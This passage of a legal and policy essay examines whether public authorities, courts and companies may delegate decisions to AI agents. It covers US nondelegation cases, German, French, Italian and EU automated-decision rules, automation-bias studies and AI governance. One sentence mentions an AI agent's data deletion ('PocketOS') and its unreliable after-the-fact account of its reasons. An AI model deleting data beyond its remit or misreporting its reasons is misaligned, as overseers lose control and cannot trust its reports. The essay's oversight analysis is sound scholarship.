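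The Sixth Circuit ruled first. In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, decided in December 2025, it upheld the law because the Authority cannot impose a sanction without oversight. An administrative law judge at the FTC can review the sanction, and the FTC may then review it too. The FTC could also make rules that limit the Authority's investigations or require it to ask permission before taking any enforcement action.

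The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court stressed that the Authority can open investigations, impose fines and sue without the FTC's approval, and that the FTC cannot countermand its decisions to investigate or charge someone. Penalties take effect immediately unless a judge or the FTC pauses them. The court thought "tail end" review came too late to put the FTC in charge, partly because people facing a penalty might settle first.

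The trucking agency easily satisfies the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, because companies can appeal to an official and the agency can tighten its control over the AI agent at any time. But the challengers in that case attacked the whole statute, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. A single company could bring a narrower claim, with evidence that the agent had fined it overnight and that the official upheld every fine without reading the file.

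The Fifth Circuit's objection seems stronger for software than for horse racing, because an AI agent could issue 10,000 fines before anyone hears the first appeal. A small company might pay a $900 fine rather than contest it, and then no official would see the case. The agency could meet much of the objection by keeping powers the FTC lacked, such as the power to stop an investigation or hold back any fine over a set amount. Its position would be worse if a vendor ran the agent as a service and the contract allowed officials only to reverse fines on appeal.

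Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeals, and the federal government wants it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), filed in the Oklahoma case, describes the Authority's job as proposing rules and assisting the FTC. The two courts disagree, more or less, about whether the Authority merely assists. The petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided since then whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional.

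### Who receives the power

In all these cases someone receives delegated power, but with an AI agent it is not obvious who the recipient is. The software itself is a poor candidate, because the private nondelegation doctrine covers power given to a person or entity outside the government, and under the Restatement a program is only an instrument. Coglianese and Lehr add that delegating to the coal producers was so objectionable because the producers had a conflict of interest, and that an algorithm has no business of its own to protect.

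The vendor does have a business to protect. If it trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and updates it without notice, it may have done more to define "unsafe" than the official who typed the prompt. If it also sells route-planning software to the largest trucking companies, a small rival that the agent fines has much the same complaint as the small coal producers of 1936. To supervise the vendor properly, the agency would need to check individual fines, test the model and be able to refuse updates. A company that sells a general-purpose model and has never heard of the trucking statute is harder to describe as exercising federal power. It is more like a firm that makes breathalysers for the police.

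If neither the software nor the vendor has received the power, the agency still has it and would have a good answer to a private nondelegation claim. But a court might still ask which official exercised the power.

Alexander Volokh, a law professor at Emory University, doubts that there is a single private nondelegation doctrine. In *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023), he argues that courts have treated several separate rules as one. The intelligible-principle test is the same whether the recipient is public or private. Due process protects people from decision-makers with a stake in the result, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who may hold federal office. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cited his article in *Consumers' Research* when she expressed scepticism about the doctrine.

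Volokh's approach makes the AI problem easier to analyse. The small trucking company's complaint about the vendor's big customers is a due process complaint, and having an official sign each fine may not resolve it. If the company complains instead that "unsafe" is too vague, the intelligible-principle test applies and the vendor's interests are irrelevant.

### Appointing the people in charge

Under the Appointments Clause, a person who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority is an officer of the United States. The president normally appoints officers with the Senate's consent, so that the people who carry out the law answer to someone the voters elected.

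The Fifth Circuit held that the Appointments Clause does not apply to the horseracing Authority because, under Supreme Court precedent, the Authority is not part of the government. Volokh argued otherwise in a brief for two think tanks. The Reason Foundation's summary of the brief, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, argues that the Authority's members are officers because of the power they exercise, even if they are nominally private. Berry (2026) made a similar argument for the Cato Institute in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

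An AI agent that issues fines seems to exercise significant authority, but it cannot hold an office, and the Senate cannot question it. The clause is better read as requiring a properly appointed person to have the final word on what the software does than as having nothing to do with software. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests that this might not require much. No Senate-confirmed official could review the decisions of certain patent judges, so the Supreme Court gave the head of the patent office the power to do so, adding that the head need not review every decision. By analogy, the transport agency might comply by letting a confirmed official reverse any of the agent's fines, even if the official rarely did.

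If Volokh and Berry are right, the clause might also apply to some people at the vendor. Suppose one of its engineers sets the score above which a company is fined, and nobody in government can change it. The engineer then has considerable federal power, though no official appointed them. But Congress never created the engineer's job, so it is probably not a "position established by law".

### Judges

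Judges may get help with their work but may not delegate the power to decide cases. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a busy federal judge had sent two complicated antitrust cases to a private lawyer for trial. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring him to take them back, and said he had come close to abdicating his judicial function.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a judge had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the findings of fact. The Supreme Court criticized the practice but said that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own.

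The Wisconsin Supreme Court came closer to the question of delegating to AI in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The sentencing judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret method to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The court let judges consider such scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence. The court based these limits on due process, so the case only indirectly supports a rule against delegating decisions to software.

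Court administrators have addressed delegation more directly. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance that lets judges and their staff use AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. That October two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, said they had withdrawn faulty orders drafted with AI. An intern had used ChatGPT on one, and a law clerk had used Perplexity on the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks. Judges have long relied on clerks and interns for drafts, so the missing checks are more worrying than the delegated drafting.

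California's court rules required state courts to adopt a policy on generative AI by December 2025 if they allow its use. Under a separate standard, judges who use it in their own work on cases should take reasonable steps to check what it produces.

None of this settles whether a judge may sign an opinion that an AI agent wrote if the judge has checked it carefully and agrees with it. *Anderson* suggests that the opinion would still be the court's own. Justice Sheehan's view in the Quebec arbitration case, that writing the reasons is part of deciding, supports the opposite conclusion.

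## Statutes on automated decisions and what counts as human involvement

American and British courts mostly have to judge software by rules that judges developed for ministers, agencies and trade boards. Several European countries have rules written for automated decisions. Some of these rules bar software from certain decisions altogether, while others allow it to decide provided that a person takes a real part. The drafters had credit scores and fixed-rule programs in mind, so applying the rules to AI agents still requires some argument.

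### Germany: no software where there is discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act covers administrative acts, which are official rulings on individual cases, such as granting or refusing a permit. According to Ludwigs and Velling, the section came from a law modernising tax procedure and dates from January 1, 2017. Under the text in lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once a case meets the statutory conditions, and the word "may" usually signals it. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether a case meets a condition at all. Examiners have this latitude when they mark an essay, for example, because a court will not re-mark it.

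A provision on broadcasting fees, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, gives the kind of permission that section 35a requires by letting regional public broadcasters issue fee notices without human involvement. Most households owe the same flat fee, so the notices usually require little judgment, but the provision still repeats the bar on automating decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgment.

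Section 35a binds authorities but not the legislature, which has set a different rule for social benefits. Under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. Some German legal scholars argue for a similar approach generally, under which discretion would rule out automation only when a case might have special circumstances.

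Whether German law allows a decision to be fully automated depends on the kind of legal power the authority is exercising, however good the software is. Section 35a does not let an AI agent that can read a letter and weigh an excuse decide any more than a program that only compares two numbers. The agent may still draft and recommend, because the section covers only acts that an authority issues entirely by automatic means.

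### France and Italy: keeping control of the algorithm

French law depends more on the kind of software used. In 2018 the French parliament allowed authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council. They argued that self-learning algorithms would let the administration give up its power to make rules. In *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, the Council upheld the law because it allowed algorithms to apply only rules and criteria that the responsible authority had set in advance.

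The Council also required authorities to understand and control an algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the only basis for an individual decision. Article 47 of the French data protection act now includes this duty to explain and bars authorities from deciding administrative appeals by software alone.

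Two years later a students' union challenged the secrecy of the algorithms that universities used to sort applicants. The Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* describes the case, which was mainly about access to the algorithms. But the Council also relied on the fact that universities could not base a decision on an algorithm alone and had to assess each applicant's merits.

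The 2018 limit might still apply to an AI agent, even though a language model does not normally change its own weights while people use it. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases and consults them in later ones is closer to revising its rules. An authority also loses control if its vendor can replace the model overnight, although then the company is making the revision. The duty to explain may be the bigger obstacle. An authority can produce the agent's instructions and the documents it read, but the agent's own account of its reasons would be no more reliable than the one Crane received after the PocketOS deletion.

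Italy's conditions came from a dispute over an algorithm that the education ministry had used to run a national round of teacher transfers. The teachers could not find out how it worked. In ruling 8472 of December 13, 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, required the authority to make the algorithm knowable and comprehensible and to prevent it from discriminating. The court also required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or overturning the result.

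Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, distinguishes an early phase of Italian case law, in which discretion was a possible limit on algorithms, from the phase that produced these conditions. In December 2019 the court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions, a position that differs from Germany's. Italian legislators later wrote the conditions into the 2023 public contracts code. A 2025 law on AI goes further for public bodies in general, giving AI a supporting role and making a person solely responsible for the decision. A later ruling collected in Benelli's *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (2025) distinguishes an algorithmic decision from an algorithm that only supports a decision left strictly to people.

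The 2019 wording has a gap, because a person who can overturn results may never look at one. If the ability to overturn them is enough, the wording requires little more than the US Supreme Court did when it held that an agency's approval suffices however freely the agency gives it.

### When a score is already the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces its Article 22 to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one.

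European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. A decision is exempt if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exemptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

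An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. The authorities' guidelines require meaningful review, under conditions much like those Lord Sales later proposed for officials.

The rules are harder to apply when one company runs the software and another makes the final choice. A German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only general information, arguing that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

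The court did not say how strongly a decision must rely on a score, but in the case before it, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a poor score. The same reasoning might cover an AI agent that ranks 600 job applicants for an employer who interviews the top ten. A human chooses whom to hire, but no human has considered the other 590. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to hiring is an inference.

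A further ruling in February 2025 dealt with what the person is entitled to know. According to Rijo, an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and must submit any trade secret claim to the authority or a court. A company that rents an AI agent from a vendor may be unable to give that explanation.

The largest Article 22 case so far involved Uber. Its systems automatically flagged and suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator's deputy chair said a human should have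 reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed restructuring it in November 2025, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member governments appeared to have dropped that idea from their own version. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus Third Compromise text* (2026), a draft from May, would clarify more narrowly that an organisation using the contract exception could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed their position in October 2026 and were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its own.

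### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on February 5, 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation may make most significant decisions by software alone. It must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, described this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. While the bill was before Parliament, the Public Law Project objected that people would lose their protection against automated decisions unless sensitive data was involved.

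The Act treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", but does not define that term. It only requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability. Ministers may also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

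The same section sets a much lower threshold for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who clicks through 400 recommendations without reading them has had that opportunity, although a council officer who did the same would probably not have been meaningfully involved. The different wording suggests that Parliament was aware of this distinction.

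The timing of human involvement also matters. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft guide, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The sorting is an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it, and presumably remains one even though a doctor eventually sees every patient. According to the guide, organisations that misidentify the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point.

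The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many with automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The regulator chose whom to interview, so the finding does not give a national rate. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), on the UK public sector, calls for review that is timely and competent as well as meaningful. The final official guidance had still not been published in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

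### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for essential benefits. The Act also requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

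The Act does not usually require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

The duty was due to apply to benefit systems from August 2, 2026, but has not started. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member governments gave final approval to amendments in June. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for benefit systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

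Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The drafters evidently knew that a human reviewer might add nothing to the machine's decision, although being aware of the bias may do little to correct it.

### Whether reviewers add judgment

Experiments on automated advice support the drafters' concern. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates in 1,526 scenarios. Some had no AI advice, while others saw recommendations from simulated AI systems with different degrees of racial preference. Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates in up to 90 percent of cases. Some people followed the advice even though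 they thought it was poor or unimportant.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they are still misled often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. A council officer reviewing many hardship claims is probably at least as easy to mislead as a senior radiologist, especially since a hardship claim has no scan to check.

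*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) is weaker evidence against this than it first seems. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, in which participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. That is mainly a reason to doubt that officials defer more to software than to people. The comparison does not test whether they defer too much to both, and they may have been approving colleagues' recommendations with little scrutiny for years. The last experiment also followed a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

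The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a fairly small effect. The losses were in decision-making tasks. When people alone outperformed the AI, however, adding the AI improved the result.

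That pattern supports placing reviewers where they have information the software lacks, for instance because they can phone the claimant. It gives less support to having someone recheck what the software already does well. None of these experiments involved caseworkers handling real benefit claims, and today's models may outperform people on more of the work. An authority could cheaply test its own reviewers by having them record a provisional view before they see the recommendation, or by adding known errors to the queue. It would be hard to describe a reviewer who catches none of those errors as meaningfully involved.

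### One refusal under three sets of rules

Suppose a public authority pays a winter heating grant to households with savings below a fixed limit. It "may" also pay a household above the limit if a refusal would cause hardship. Maria's savings are €300 over the limit, and she explains in a letter that most of those savings are for her mother's funeral next week. An AI agent reads her application and the letter, finds no hardship and sends a refusal that no official has seen.

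Under section 35a of the German act, the refusal is unlawful because "may" gives the authority discretion. It would be unlawful even if the agent had weighed the funeral sensibly. The authority could automate grants to households below the limit if a legal provision allowed it, since those cases involve no discretion. If the grant is a social benefit under the Social Code, section 31a applies instead, and Maria's letter is a good reason for an official to handle the case. An automated refusal might be lawful if the applicant had sent no letter.

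Article 22 of the GDPR also applies in Germany, whether or not the decision involves discretion. It covers the refusal because the refusal has a legal effect. The exception for contracts doesn't apply because there is no contract, and consent is a doubtful basis when the authority holds money that Maria needs. The authority therefore needs a law that permits the automated decision and protects her interests. Article 22 would allow a member state to pass such a law even if it let software assess hardship. From December 2027, the AI Act would also require a person with the necessary competence and authority to oversee the agent.

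In Britain, a council could send Maria the same refusal without breaching the new data protection rules, provided that it told her about the automated decision and offered her the safeguards. If she had written about cancer treatment instead of a funeral, her letter would contain health data, and the council would need either her explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. But the 2025 Act does not give the council a power to automate its decisions or remove the rule against fettering discretion. The refusal could comply with data protection law and still be unlawful because nobody had exercised the council's discretion.

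If a caseworker confirms Maria's refusal along with 199 others in an hour, without opening her letter, Section 35a no longer applies because the decision is not entirely automatic. But German courts treat a failure to exercise discretion as a separate legal error. Under Article 22, the decision is still solely automated because the caseworker was not meaningfully involved. The same is probably true in Britain, so Maria can ask for a human to intervene. That person may well see the agent's refusal and reasons before reading what she wrote.

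## Whether a lawful delegation is also legitimate

A delegation is lawful if the rules allow it, and legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even when a decision goes against them. If an authority uses software to refuse Maria a heating grant, the rules on automated decisions determine whether it may lawfully do so, but not whether she has good reason to accept the refusal.

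A delegation can be lawful without being legitimate, and the reverse is also possible. Parliament could pass an act that let a program decide hardship claims and excused councils from giving reasons. A refusal under that act would be lawful, but Maria could not tell whether the program had understood that her savings were for a funeral. Suppose instead that a German authority's AI agent reads her letter, pays her under published criteria and explains why, while an official monitors its work and corrects mistakes. Section 35a would still make the payment unlawful because the authority had discretion. Yet apart from that breach, Maria and the other applicants would have little to complain about.

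### Someone who answers and explains

One argument for keeping decisions human is that somebody must answer for them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes three conditions for accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens: information, debate and judgment. Roughly, somebody independent must be able to find out what happened, question those responsible and impose consequences.

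Software can supply the information, but imposing consequences on it serves no purpose. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) notes that an artificial agent need not have anything like fear for a penalty to increase. It argues that people hold one another responsible in order to maintain or improve society, and that only humans should therefore be held to account. If a department retrains a program or switches it off after criticism, the department is the one responding to that criticism.

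This shows that a person must answer for a decision, but not that the same person must make it. Under *Carltona*, ministers answer for decisions they never saw. An official could answer for an AI agent's decisions in the same way, provided the official understands the agent well enough to spot problems and has the power to stop it. Without that understanding and power, the official would only be taking the blame for the agent's decisions.

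People are also owed reasons, at least for some decisions. English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but courts usually require them for decisions that resemble a judge's. In *Doody*, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set a prisoner's tariff, the minimum time to serve, must show "how his mind is working". Sales warns that opaque software makes errors harder to find and future decisions harder to improve. In his earlier paper, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), he suggested that if a public body cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and have a human official make it again.

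An AI agent can write fluent reasons for any decision, but they may not be the reasons it actually decided that way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Eric Posner, a law professor, raised this doubt in an April 2026 lecture. But he also described a gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them.

The evidence supports him. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and algorithms. In one study, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but they appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. American federal courts apply trademark tests with as many as thirteen factors, but judges appear to use only two.

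Opacity is therefore a weak reason to prefer human decision-makers to software, though it is a good reason to demand evidence of how a decision was made. Software may even be easier to examine. A council could rerun Maria's application with the funeral left out and see whether the answer changed, a test it cannot run on a caseworker who remembers the file.

### Being heard by a person

Sales makes a different argument, based on fairness and dignity. He cites research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to whether they think the procedure was fair. On his account, fairness consists of human responses such as empathy and open-mindedness. An oral hearing can give the decision-maker useful information, and it also gives the person affected the experience of being listened to by a fellow human being.

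He also objects that the models in automated systems are often built on the assumption that past behaviour is the best guide to the future, which overlooks people's capacity to change. In areas such as welfare and social housing, he wants human decision-makers to act as "safety-valves" when the usual rule would produce an unfair result.

These points vary in strength. A bail judge who reads a list of previous convictions also predicts the future from the past. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. This is less of a problem for an AI agent that reads letters and can send unusual cases to an official. Solove and Matsumi also doubt that algorithms will ever be ready for the emotional and moral side of judging people.

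Better software cannot give people the experience of being heard, though many officials do not give it either. The caseworker who confirmed 200 refusals in an hour, for example, never opened Maria's letter.

### Permission from the public

Public power also needs authorisation from the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives its top grade to arrangements that are authorised through a deliberative legislative process and justified in terms that people with very different beliefs could reasonably accept. An arrangement fails if private actors exercise something like government authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) raises a similar concern about private companies whose rules govern speech and access on a huge scale, leaving that power without a recognised source.

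A statute that lets a program make decisions addresses part of this concern. But an old clause about "computer programs", like Australia's, is weak evidence that the public agreed to let a language model judge hardship. A vendor's update can also change how the model judges it. Clearer statutes and control over updates could solve both problems without putting a person in charge of each case. A legislature would go too far only if it gave software a power that later voters could not take back.

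### The case for letting software decide

These arguments tend to compare software with an attentive official who has time for everyone, but real decision-makers can be much worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges even though cases were assigned at random. An applicant's future may therefore depend on which judge gets the case. Sales accepts that no official handling immigration or welfare claims could check each decision against all the earlier ones, as an automated system can.

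Posner's experiments support the same conclusion. In deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. In a war crimes case, the human judges were slightly swayed by how sympathetic the defendant was, but the models were not. Posner thinks this rigidity may be a weakness, and in a hardship claim it would be, but an unpopular defendant might prefer it.

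*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies bail hearings in a large American city, where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and could override its recommendation. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

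Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. Angelova and colleagues used these differences to estimate how defendants would have behaved under the algorithm. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge did not look worse just for being more lenient.

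On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides no better than random, and 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and racial fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events, and they detained more low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

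Refusing to delegate can hurt the people a human decision-maker is supposed to protect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which following an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which varied whether the judge saw a risk assessment, gave a less favourable result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The assessment alone and Llama 3, a now old language model, would each have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

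The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Wisconsin cases where the judge did not see the assessment, it recommended cash bail for about 37 percent of defendants and the judge required it for 25 percent. A system that recommends bail more often will usually recommend it unnecessarily more often, so part of the gap may come from where the designers set the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding release rates equal.

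Neither study can establish where the cut-off should be. That depends on how many harmless people a community is willing to jail to prevent one crime, which predictions cannot determine, however accurate they are.

Human appeals are not a complete safeguard either. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting grades that were correctly low. If flawed human reviewers raise those grades, the appeals add errors. Huq would focus review on the system's overall performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. But a program with an excellent record may still be wrong about Maria, and she needs a way to get the decision in her own case corrected.

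### What people accept

In surveys, people mostly prefer AI to assist with decisions rather than make them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that Americans were more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them alone. In the UK, 72 percent of 3,513 people surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

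People may become more accepting of AI once they have looked closely at a particular use. Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) describes discussions about Magic Notes, an AI tool for social care. Only 13 percent of participants were satisfied with existing services, and after discussion 74 percent thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. However, Magic Notes assists social workers, so this result is little evidence about whether people would accept software deciding who receives care.

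Being able to appeal to a human seems to reassure people less than lawmakers might hope. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on welfare decisions in which telling participants they could appeal to a human administrator increased their trust only slightly.

Public opinion is useful evidence of legitimacy but does not prove it. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) discusses people's preference for human decision-makers even where algorithms generally do better. A lack of protest does not show that people have accepted a system either, since they may not know about it. NatCen found that only 18 percent of UK adults knew about the use of AI in welfare assessments.

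### When AI helps to govern AI

The same arguments apply when AI helps decide how to regulate AI. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for guidance. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may drift from the purpose it gave them. Somebody who relies on an advanced AI system to write safety rules has the same two problems. Caputo draws several lessons:

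- People should delegate only for specific and limited purposes, with guidance like the intelligible principle that Congress must give an agency.
- They might reserve some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under substantial human instruction and oversight.
- The AI should give reasons and follow set procedures, so that people who cannot judge its answer can still check how it reached it.
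- It should take comments from the public into account and respond to them.

Courts require agencies to give their true reasons and not invent better ones later, but they cannot observe an official's thinking. Caputo thinks that studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning could eventually offer more assurance about its reasons than courts get from human agencies.

One of Caputo's examples is a company that must decide when a new AI model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. Setting that threshold takes knowledge of the model's abilities and of dangers in fields from biology to cybersecurity. He thinks an AI could reasonably do much of the work if it had clear guidance and followed the required process, though an accountable human might still need to accept or reject its proposal.

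The company might tell an AI agent to choose a threshold for when a model needs a full evaluation. The threshold must trigger that evaluation before a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. The agent studies earlier models and proposes fully evaluating every model that scores above 60 percent on a set of laboratory problems. It publishes its reasons and responds to outside biologists, one of whom thinks 60 is too high. A named executive then decides on the threshold.

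The agent can estimate how many dangerous models a threshold of 60 would miss and how many harmless ones a threshold of 40 would send for expensive testing. Choosing how many misses to tolerate is like choosing the bail cut-off. This may be why Caputo would reserve decisions about critical risk thresholds, even though he would let an AI propose a threshold for testing. The two positions are consistent if the executive sets the tolerable risk before the agent starts work. An executive who sees only the number 60 may accept a level of risk without realising it.

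Having a second AI check the first would not solve this. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that when one AI system reviews another, the chain of authorisation gets longer but still does not end with a person.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and offers no final rules for when to delegate. He also acknowledges that administrative law does not fit many of the problems in AI governance, and that both fields are changing quickly as the Supreme Court reconsiders basic doctrines.

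### What could justify a permanent bar

A permanent bar on delegation needs an argument that would hold even if the software never made a mistake. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* offers one by describing a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that are legitimate only if human authority is present in the act of deciding, because software cannot bear responsibility for them. This claim is too strong for routine decisions, since an official can be responsible for a system without making each decision. It is more convincing for choices such as whether to go to war or how much risk of crime justifies jailing someone. Voters hold leaders responsible for making those choices, and a leader who only supervised the software that made them would not be doing that job.

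Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges are undesirable in principle, because even one that accurately predicted what a good human judge would do would base its prediction on correlations among features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. This argument depends on a factual claim about how the software works, so it would be much weaker if researchers could show that a model's decisions were based on the legally relevant facts.

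The dignity argument is more durable but covers fewer decisions. If a parent who may lose custody of a child is owed a hearing before another person, better software cannot replace that hearing. The person who listens must also be able to change the result, or the hearing is a formality. Most decisions about parking permits and flat-rate fees involve no such hearing, so the argument does not justify keeping software out of them.

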